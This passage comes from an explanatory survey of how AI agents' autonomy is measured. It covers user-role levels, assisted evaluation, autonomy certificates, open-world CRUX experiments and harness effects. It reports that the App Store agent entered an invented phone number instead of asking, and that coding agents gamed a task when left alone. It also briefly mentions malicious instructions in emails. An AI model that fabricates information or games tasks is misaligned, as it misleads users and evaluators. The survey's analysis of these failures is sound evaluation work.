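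None of these papers measures how far the mismatch undermines written domains. To test this, an evaluator could take a dozen deployed agents with written domains, switch off their fallbacks, and give each agent two random samples of tasks in a test environment, one from inside its domain and one from just outside. If errors were much rarer inside, the written boundary would follow the real one closely enough to be useful. If the error rates were about the same, Ryan and McDermid's objection would be close to decisive. A second test could use incident records to measure the share of serious failures in which every written condition held and there was no sign that the agent had left its domain. Written domains would most likely do well on permissions and software versions, which ordinary programs can check, and badly on the content of messages and photographs.

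Two people who describe the same agent must first be able to produce the same domain. In the first step of Hsu and colleagues' programme, reviewers separately classify the same example deployments and then compare their answers. If they disagree about whether an agent's domain includes a request, nobody can say whether a failure on that request counts against the autonomy claim.

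## Second view: rate autonomy by what the user still has to do

The second view bases the whole autonomy rating on one row of the written operating domain's tables, the row on human roles. Many buyers will look for that row first because it shows how much of their staff's time the agent will take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

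On this definition, autonomy is a design decision, and a developer can raise or lower it without changing the agent's capability or environment. A strong agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple enough. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy.

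Users often don't know what they still have to do. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they were unsure how much it would do in response. A label stating the user's job might have helped them more than a benchmark score would.

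### Five roles for the user

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits what the agent produces | Either side can hand over control; both see the progress |
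| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice, preferences and corrections while the agent does most of the work | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions, supplies passwords, clears blockages | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five levels. It can browse the web, run code and write documents on its user's computer. The user asks it to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

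At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She does the data analysis herself and leaves the reading to the agent. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells her, and she decides whether to get it. She can rewrite the agent's notes or take over its work at any point.

At L4, the agent shows her the plan only to inform her. It chooses the datasets, asks her for a password when it reaches a login page, and skips other articles it can't open. Before writing the report, it proposes a format and waits for her approval. The model, tools and request are the same as at L2, but she does far less and has far less say in the result.

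SAE International's levels for cars list the fallback separately from the driving, whereas this scale combines the two. An L4 user approves payments, which she can plan for, and rescues the agent when it gets stuck, which she can't. A clerk who checks in twice a day could approve the payments, but rescuing the agent may require somebody within minutes.

### Assisted evaluation

An ordinary benchmark can't measure an agent's autonomy level if that level can change while the agent's capability stays the same. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, helps when the agent asks and records the help. The evaluator looks for the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, T.

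1. The evaluator runs the agent on the tasks without any help. If it reaches T, it is L5.
2. If it falls short, the standby user adds the kind of help an L4 user gives, such as approvals and rejections, and logs it.
3. Each further round adds the help of the next level down (advice, then shared work, then direction) until the agent reaches T.
4. The evaluator compares the log with the descriptions of the levels and assigns one.

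Suppose the kitchenware shop in Cork also wants an agent to write product pages from its suppliers' data sheets. The shop picks 50 products, counts a page as correct if a clerk finds no errors in it, and sets T at 90 per cent. All the numbers here are invented.

| Round | Help available | Correct pages | Help logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 of 50 (62%) | None |
| 2 | Passwords and approvals (L4) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 9 passwords |
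| 3 | Answers to questions as well (L3) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 9 passwords, 15 answers |

The agent passes T in the third round, so it is L3. Someone at the shop has to be available to tell it whether "sand" and "beige" are the same colour.

With T at 80 per cent, the same results would have made the agent L4, and with T at 60 per cent, L5. The level also depends on the tasks. Nine of the failures in the first round came from suppliers' login pages, so a shop whose suppliers email their data sheets would have seen 40 correct pages without any help. The sample is also small. A result of 46 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 81 to 97 per cent, so the shop can't be confident that the agent reaches 90.

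*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the greatest task complexity it can handle alone, from start to finish, above a set success rate. This makes autonomy a matter of capability. Feng and colleagues reject that view and define autonomy by what the developer designed, but their own test partly depends on capability because it measures how much help the agent needs to succeed.

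How much help an agent needs can differ from how much it asks for, and a buyer needs to know both. An agent that never asks anything and gets half its pages wrong is L5 by design, but it would fail the first round. Another agent might check every colour name with the user but go ahead when nobody answers. It could pass the first round and earn an L5, then interrupt the shop all day. In the invented results, nine of the fifteen questions were about pages the agent had got right in an earlier round without asking, and it asked nothing about the four pages it got wrong.

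Rating an agent L1 takes five rounds. To save effort, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects, then adding help after a failure or removing it after a success. This works only if extra help never hurts. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in six domains with different amounts of human participation. Working with a human as an equal partner recovered up to 65.4 per cent of the tasks that had failed under full automation, but giving the human still more authority brought smaller gains and sometimes losses. An evaluator who starts in the middle, sees a failure and adds help could therefore miss a success that needed less help. The middle rounds also have few ready-made tests, at least in data science. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) found that most evaluations in that field cover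 either assistants following a person's steps or agents working alone.

Counting interventions gives a finer measure than five levels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k human interventions) / (all tasks)

In the shop's third round, 28 of the correct pages needed no help, 12 needed one intervention and 6 needed two. TCR@0, TCR@1 and TCR@2 are therefore 56, 80 and 92 per cent. The shop would learn more from this curve than from "L3".

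The count still depends on the harness. Kolluri and colleagues study agents that must get approval for actions that might result from malicious instructions in an email or on a web page. In their example, an email contains ten tasks, and a person can either approve ten separate actions or endorse the email once. Endorsement cuts the count from ten to one, but that one decision covers all ten actions. The count measures how often the agent interrupts someone, but it is a poor measure of how much judgement that person supplies.

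Researchers also disagree on what counts as help. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), a question about something only the user can know does not lower an agent's autonomy score, so the nine passwords would not count against it. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes reporting the number of mandatory human checkpoints divided by the number of consequential decisions. This ratio leaves out any help people give between checkpoints.

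### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts, tools) and its environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company.

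The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer runs its own private tests, then grants the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, much as a software change voids Tuan and Sanyal's trust certificate, although minor changes could go through a quicker renewal. Developers could also use certificates when they combine agents, because a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions and a team of only L5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

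The certificate sets an upper limit on an agent's autonomy, which is useful to a regulator who wants to know that the agent will stop and ask. A company launching an agent instead claims that the user can leave it alone. If the company advertises an L4-certified agent as needing no human involvement, the certificate can be used to show that the claim is false. But it doesn't show that the agent works well, because an agent can ask for approval whenever it should and still do the job badly.

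Assisted evaluation tests whether the agent succeeds, but an agent that needs advice may not ask for it. An issuer would therefore need a second test that counts how often the agent stops on tasks where it should. Even a reliable ceiling on autonomy can make an agent seem safer than it is. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that can earn its own revenue after one simple approval is about as risky as an L5 agent that can earn it without approval.

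### Rating a mathematical result

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Tony Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) apply a similar idea to a single piece of work. (The five user roles are Kevin Feng's.) They present Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. Mathematicians they consulted wanted openness about both the AI's role and the importance of the result, so the group grades the two separately. H means primarily human work, C means a collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A means essentially autonomous work. A number from 0 to 4 rates mathematical significance, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough.

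The grade comes with a "human-AI interaction card", which lists who contributed what, in order, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The card below, reworded in simpler language, is for a paper by Lee and Seo that the DeepMind group grades C2, a collaboration of publishable standard.

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Human | Asks for an inequality about independent sets in graphs |
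| Gemini 3 Deep Think (a model) | Gives a fully correct solution |
| Human | Asks for a harder extension |
| Aletheia | Gives an outline of a proof, with the crucial ideas |
| Human | Works out the details and finds simpler proofs |

The card shows that, for the harder result, it was largely the AI that had the ideas and people who filled in the details. A reader who saw only the letter C might guess the opposite.

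But a card covers only the exchange that succeeded. In December 2025 the group ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it returned 212 candidate answers. Mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200 of these. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question as Erdős meant it, some with solutions that were already in the literature. A card for one of the new solutions could be two lines long, a question and a correct answer, and leave out the people who went through 212 answers to find it. The group publishes these figures elsewhere in the paper. Its definitions, though, allow a result to count as "essentially autonomous" even when people had to sort the good answers from the bad, and a customer who had to do that sorting would probably disagree.

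### How much autonomy users allow

Developers design an agent for a certain role, but users decide how closely to keep to that role. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The paper treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed.

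Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between one stop and the next, lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. That fits the claim that autonomy and capability are separate, although turn length is a rough measure because it also falls when models get faster and rises when users set more ambitious tasks.

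The share of sessions that users let run without any manual approval rose with experience, from about 20 per cent for new users to over 40 per cent for those with 750 sessions behind them. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for beginners. This behaviour is hard to place on a single scale, because these users had moved towards the observer's role in how rarely they required approval, but an observer in the five-level scheme can intervene only by switching the agent off.

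The figures also show why light supervision is poor evidence of competence. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the shift may only reflect people changing a setting. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many of them. So people may leave an agent alone because it is reliable, or because they can't keep up with it. (Another Anthropic model made these classifications, and it tended to see human involvement where there was none.)

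Figures that show both how much help an agent got and how often it succeeded are more informative. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent was doing better with less help, though these users were one company's programmers working with its own product.

Approvals need the same scrutiny, because people may click "yes" by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would ask how long people take to approve the agent's proposals and how often they edit or reject them. They would also insert wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and see whether the reviewers notice.

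### A level for a stated setting

A single level also omits the setting in which the agent reached it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and often had to give a range. They rated OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4. They rated HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, L1 to L3 while the customer sets up an agent and L5 once events trigger it automatically. These ratings are based on public documents and demonstrations, without any assisted evaluation, so they describe what the products offer, not how well they work at each level.

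Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five levels but argue that a developer's choice of level must take into account what the agent can do. More autonomy gives people fewer chances to correct the agent's errors, so a more autonomous agent stays reliable only if it can do less. They add a second scale for the agent's reach, which runs from handling supplied text, through reading outside sources, to making changes that are hard to undo. An agent that summarises new legislation for an internal dashboard and an agent that files contracts can both be L5, but the first can only produce a bad summary, while the second can make a mistake that may take a formal appeal to reverse. Safin and Balta only sketch which combinations of autonomy and reach are workable and have not measured them. They give good reasons why developers often shouldn't vary autonomy by itself,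 though they don't show that doing so is impossible.

Defenders of the second view can reply that a level was never meant to be used alone, since each certificate applies to one specification in one environment. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) applies this idea to agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis. At L2, for example, the agent drafts a flood map for an analyst to edit, and the evidence must include the map's accuracy and uncertainty. It concludes that current evidence supports only L1 and L2 for this work, and that L5 is suitable only for low-consequence parts of it, such as screening out cloudy images.

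This reply brings the second view close to the first. For the shop's new agent, a properly stated level would read: "L3 for product pages from these twelve suppliers' data sheets, with this model and harness, at a 90 per cent success rate, while a clerk is available to answer questions." That covers much of an operating domain, but it still lacks permissions, limits on inputs, signs of domain exit and a fallback. The second view also gives the operating domain's row on human roles a common vocabulary and a way to test it.

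The two views still differ on what belongs in the headline. Feng and colleagues would lead with the level and attach the setting, while on the first view a level isn't a claim until its setting is stated. The shop's results favour the first view, because lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 per cent moved the same agent from L3 to L5.

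## Third view: show the best case and publish every intervention

The first two views would tell a buyer what to expect from an agent in ordinary use. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, want to know what an agent can do at its best, with a generous budget and a person to clear obstacles. They argue that what an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be common, so seeing it succeed with help gives companies, public institutions and policymakers time to prepare. On this view, researchers may help an agent during a run if they record the help.

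Kapoor and colleagues call such a test an open-world evaluation. They contrast it on five dimensions with a benchmark, which is a large set of fixed tasks that a program grades automatically.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, cut off from the outside world | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many dependent steps |
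| Number of tasks | A large suite | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may also clear obstacles that are incidental to the ability under test |
| Method | One average score over many runs | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single dimension determines whether a case is included. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's livestream of a model playing *Pokémon Red*, although it took place in a sandbox, because it fits most of the other rows.

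### Why benchmarks mislead in both directions

A benchmark can overstate an agent's ability because developers can train a model on any task specified precisely enough for a program to grade. Test questions also leak into training data, and benchmark tasks leave out many of the complications of real work. Some habits that raise a score do harm elsewhere. For example, a model that always guesses does better on multiple-choice medical questions, but its guesses could harm patients if it were assisting a doctor.

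A benchmark can also understate ability. An otherwise capable agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. A person could solve the puzzle in seconds, but doing so for hundreds of tasks every time somebody runs the benchmark is impractical. Long tasks are also expensive. If each task cost $1,000 to run, a benchmark of 300 tasks would cost $300,000 for each model.

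The main argument for the third view is that an average can be the wrong measure. Suppose Apple wants to know whether spammers could use agents to flood its App Store. A spammer doesn't need a reliable agent. If one submission in five gets past Apple's reviewers, 1,000 submissions put 200 apps in the store, and the 800 failures do the spammer little harm. Apple therefore needs to know the upper bound, the most that an agent can do under favourable conditions. A bakery that wants one app in the store by Easter needs to know the agent's reliability, or how often a typical attempt succeeds.

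### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. For the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They kept the app simple because they were mainly interested in the steps after coding: signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public address, compliance forms and Apple's review. The run would succeed if the app was published. They also counted interventions and separated the unavoidable ones from those that reflected a limitation of the agent.

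The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the harness was OpenClaw, an open-source program for long-running agents. The researchers left OpenClaw mostly on its default settings but added a second agent, which checked the first one's output and woke it every five minutes instead of every thirty. The agent had administrator rights on a virtual Mac, where it could see the screen and control the interface. It also had GitHub, Gmail and Apple developer accounts. The team checked on it once a day.

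The setup took about eight hours of people's time and $50. Two dry runs then exposed faults in the harness. Both stopped before submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue, so the agent did not rehearse the review itself.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. This work cost $25. The ten-day wait for Apple's reply then cost about $975, because the agent kept checking for it. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed these checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

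Apple approved the app, although its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. The reviewers raised no objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

People intervened five times. The paper lists only three kinds of help for the four interventions it describes as unavoidable, but Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues give a fuller list in an April 2026 essay version with the same title.

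| What a person did | Why | How the researchers classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a security dialog, such as two-factor authentication | Apple blocks simulated clicks there | Apple's requirement |
| Logged in to the developer account | The agent had to ask for this | Apple's requirement |
| Approved the release | Apple's policy | Apple's requirement |
| Restarted OpenClaw | It had crashed | Infrastructure |
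| Suggested reusing credentials the agent already had | The agent could not find them | Limitation of the agent |

The logs also showed an error that nobody had noticed during the run. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent filled it with a made-up number, one reserved for fiction.

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's security team about the experiment four weeks before publishing it. They based six recommendations on the experiment and a survey of ten earlier projects, including a C compiler and a web browser.

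| Recommendation | What they did in the App Store run |
|---|---|
| State which ability the test measures and what a success would imply | Tested the submission process, with publication as the criterion |
| Allow help with incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how people give it | Counted and classed five interventions |
| Analyse the logs and publish them | Released the full logs |
| Monitor the agent in real time | Checked once a day, and found the phone number only afterwards |
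| Do dry runs first | Did two, without submission |
| Report the cost | Gave the total and a breakdown by phase |

Almost every earlier project they surveyed had omitted a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and capability. Their own survey shows how easily a record of help becomes vague, because it describes the human role in each project in only a word or two, such as "monitoring" or "collaborative". It lists the Pokémon run as "setup-only", but elsewhere the paper cites the same run as an example of human intervention.

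### Which help counts as incidental

Help is incidental if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, so the label depends on how the researchers define that ability. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to test the slow, bureaucratic side of publishing software, including "configuring accounts and credentials". A two-factor login is arguably part of that. They can reply that Apple designed the login dialog to keep programs out, so it doesn't measure the agent's ability. That is reasonable if the question is what agents could do once somebody removes the barrier, but a customer who buys the agent today still has to be there to approve the login.

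The spam warning also depends on how many apps one approval covers. If a person has to approve a dialog for every app, the number of people a spammer can hire limits the number of spam apps. If one approval covers a thousand apps, that limit hardly matters. The experiment published only one app, so it doesn't show which is the case.

The crash was harder to classify, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their decision was a judgement. Apple didn't require the restart, and the model had made no mistake. They classed the crash as an infrastructure problem, but a customer who buys the model together with OpenClaw would see it as a product failure and count two avoidable interventions instead of one.

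They did count the lost credentials against the agent, but called this a memory management problem, not a gap in capability, because the agent recovered after a hint. It found a stored access key, so it didn't need to log in. The hint was small, but the agent had asked for help because it was stuck, and nobody knows whether it would have found the key by itself.

The invented phone number doesn't appear in the count because nobody intervened. If the agent had asked for a real number, as it should have, there would have been six interventions instead of five. The researchers had told the agent they would judge it on unnecessary requests for help, although it could freely hand over some obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. They suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. Whatever the cause, an agent scores better on a simple count if it guesses when it ought to ask.

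Human help can also determine whether an agent succeeds. In one of the surveyed projects, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents gamed the task when left alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. Comparing results with and without help, like the second view's assisted evaluation, is more informative than arguing afterwards about which interventions were incidental.

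Researchers can settle some of these disputes in advance by writing down what help they will allow and who would have to provide it in normal use. Kapoor and colleagues did part of this. Before the run, they reserved two steps for people, setting up the developer account and releasing the app, but their list did not cover a crash of the harness.

### One success and a success rate

The App Store run was a single full attempt. An agent that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time could still succeed on its first try, so one success does not rule out a low success rate. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that a best-case run can show that a task is feasible but reveals little about a typical attempt.

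A company that makes a launch video can also try several times and show only the best take. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Otherwise, the company has at least one success to show. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. An agent that fails four times out of five therefore has about an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one good take in ten attempts.

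| Success rate of the agent | At least one success in ten attempts | Ten successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Practically 0 |
| 20% | 89% | Practically 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

The middle column measures feasibility and barely differs between an agent that works half the time and one that almost always works, while the last column measures reliability and differs widely between them. The calculation is rough because real attempts are rarely fully independent. The same obstacle may stop all of them, and developers usually fix the harness between takes. A viewer who doesn't know how many takes there were can't make even this estimate.

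Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or "pass@k" for a large k, alongside the best case. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with every extra attempt and belongs in the middle column. It suits Apple's question about spammers. For the bakery, the developer should report how many of all the attempts, including abandoned ones, succeeded and how much help each attempt had. The reported cost should also include failed attempts. If the app-building agent succeeded one time in five, and failures cost as much as successes, a published app would cost about $5,000 on average.

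Some newer tests measure repeated success directly. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that grades agents on the records they leave behind and checks whether they can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent with a 90 per cent success rate would do so only about 12 per cent of the time.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran each of seven leading models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott selected the tasks for their difficulty, so the models would probably do better on routine work.

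Agents also struggle with everyday tasks. The foundation behind OpenClaw, the harness in the App Store run, has released ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks involving things such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, explains that the tasks are based on patterns in real, anonymised interactions with AI. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that on average even agents with the leading models fail to fully complete four in ten of them. None of these figures gives the success rate for publishing an app, which would take repeated App Store runs to estimate.

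From what Kapoor and colleagues published, a fair short report of their run would be:

> After two dry runs and about eight hours of setup, an agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw) built a simple breathing app and got it into the App Store in one full attempt. Apple's reviewers raised no objections. People stepped in five times: three times to meet Apple's requirements, once to restart the harness and once to help the agent find its credentials. The agent gave Apple an invented phone number. The run took ten days and cost about $1,000. One attempt is too few to estimate a success rate.

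### The second CRUX experiment

The group planned a new experiment every month or two. The second, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents could do the work of AI researchers. The group gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

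The researchers changed several practices. They judged quality by an expert's review instead of approval by Apple, which had let through a broken sound switch. They also had twelve collaborators predict the results beforehand. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30 per cent, and nine of eleven wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The paper discloses two weaker pilot runs that never went to the reviewers. The researchers also repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and found much the same failings.

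Kirgis and colleagues also included a section on their own biases, since several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In a shorter account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. They would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", people who disagree with them. *Transect* (2026) has since used the log of one run to demonstrate a tool for reading such records. Runs can be re-examined this way only when researchers share their logs.

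The paper lists three interventions. The team patched a bug in OpenClaw, gave the agents 24 more hours and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. The last two did much more than remove incidental obstacles, because the reviewers graded the papers partly on clarity. The agents failed even with this help, which makes the negative result more convincing. Help makes a success less convincing, because a reader can't tell whether the agent would have succeeded without it.

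The patch also shows how a count of interventions can miss automated help. In the first experiment, a person restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and the team recorded an intervention. In the second, the patched software reset the session automatically whenever the bug occurred, 14 times in one run and 5 in the other. Kirgis and colleagues report these resets separately, so a careful reader can find them. A company that reported only human interventions could lower its number by automating this kind of help.

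### When the caveats disappear

The most serious objection to the third view is that audiences remember the success and forget the conditions. Kapoor and colleagues warn that without careful documentation of interventions, "headline results can overstate agent autonomy". But the App Store run was carefully documented, and shorter accounts of it still omitted caveats. The body of the paper reports five interventions, while its abstract mentions "only a single avoidable manual intervention". In the second paper, Kirgis and colleagues write that a similar agent had "autonomously built and shipped an iOS app". An online summary, *open world evaluations for measuring frontier ai capabilities*, gives the cost as "roughly $25", which leaves out the ten days of waiting and 97.5 per cent of the total cost.

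Supporters of the third view can answer that this happens to every kind of autonomy claim. Carmakers' customers forget the ODD, and people will soon shorten a certificate for "L4 in this environment" to "L4" in conversation. That is true, but the risk is greater under the third view because it involves deliberately choosing the most impressive run to show. It also relies on whoever reports the run to do so in good faith. The CRUX researchers had no agent to sell and published a failure as their second result, but a vendor has good reason to film ten attempts, publish one and class most of the help as incidental.

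The number of attempts and interventions should therefore go in the same sentence as the success, as in "published an app in one attempt, with five interventions". Publishing a dated plan before the first attempt would also make it harder for a vendor to leave out failed attempts. The bakery would still need a success rate from repeated runs, but it could use the list of interventions to start writing the agent's operating domain. It can see from the list that somebody has to approve Apple's dialogs and the release, and restart the harness if it crashes. Because of the invented phone number, the bakery could also add a row allowing the agent to enter only contact details that the bakery has supplied.

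## Does the software around the model count as part of the agent?

OpenClaw's crash in the App Store run showed how hard it is to decide whether a harness's failures count against the agent, and successes raise the same problem. If an agent passes a test because its harness kept something the model would otherwise have lost, a buyer of the whole agent gets that ability, but a buyer of the model alone may not. On one prominent test in 2026, changing the harness around a single model raised its score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

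### How a harness changes the result

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Whatever it needs to know about a half-finished task has to be in the text that the harness sends it. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents doing clinical and hospital office work, write one step of a run as

cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)

The state s at step t consists of the run's history, files, plan and remaining budget. The procedure C selects the text c that the model will see. The model π outputs an action a, such as a request to open a file. The procedure U carries out the action, collects the result o and updates the state. The procedure T determines when to stop. The harness consists of C, U and T, so the model supplies only the action.

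The agent's memory depends on C. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the harness can include that reasoning in the next step's input or include only the answer. Suppose the refund agent at the kitchenware shop notices that two claims describe the same cracked dish. If the harness drops the reasoning, the agent's next input shows that it looked up two orders but not why, so the agent has to make the connection again or miss it.

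A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history grows too long, the harness can delete the oldest messages, have the model summarise them (many companies call this compaction) or do nothing and let the run fail. Wang and colleagues built a test harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time, and gave it a tight limit on text. On tasks in a web browser, the model Qwen3.6 averaged 0.44 out of 1 with summaries. Without them, the history overflowed in 67 of 72 runs, which reduced the average to 0.05. Under the models' normal, much larger limits, the harness used summaries in only 2 to 5 per cent of runs.

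Tools help only if the model can use them as the harness presents them. Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen3.6 found the right tool but then called it by name, which the harness rejected. The model scored about the same as before but used three times as much text.

Retry rules determine whether a small error ends the run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8 on 447 programming tasks in several harnesses. Some of the model's replies were cut off at the length limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, prompted the model to continue. The open-source harness OpenCode did not, so 34 of its runs ended there, and 33 of those failed.

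Checks catch errors before the agent hands in its work, but only the errors they look for. In one *Harness-Bench* task (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to collect documents from participants. It saved one person's revised CV, overlooked a declaration that was still valid and sent a needless reminder. It then checked the files it had saved, found nothing wrong and finished.

Much of a harness's effect may be on whether the agent finishes at all. Wang and colleagues could separate completion from answer quality on only two kinds of task. On those, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer than in how good the answers were. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores mostly differed by 0.02 to 0.06 between harnesses, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54.

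### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by playing. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Anyone can download 25 of the games, but the foundation bases its verified scores on a "semi-private" set, which it shows only to the companies' models.

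From the launch in March 2026, the foundation tested every model through the same plain harness, with the same instructions and no extra tools. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build task-specific software. In a trial with Duke University that illustrated the concern, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a game the designers knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

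Even a plain harness involves design choices. The one described in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, for instance, accepts an action as free text or in a structured format, and prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid.

On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent. Five days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had read the logs and found two problems in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from only a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

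OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that retains the reasoning and one that compacts the history. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48.) OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so each setting's contribution is unclear. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI also compared the 38.3 with Opus 5's 30.2, but Opus 5 earned its score on a different test, the semi-private games.

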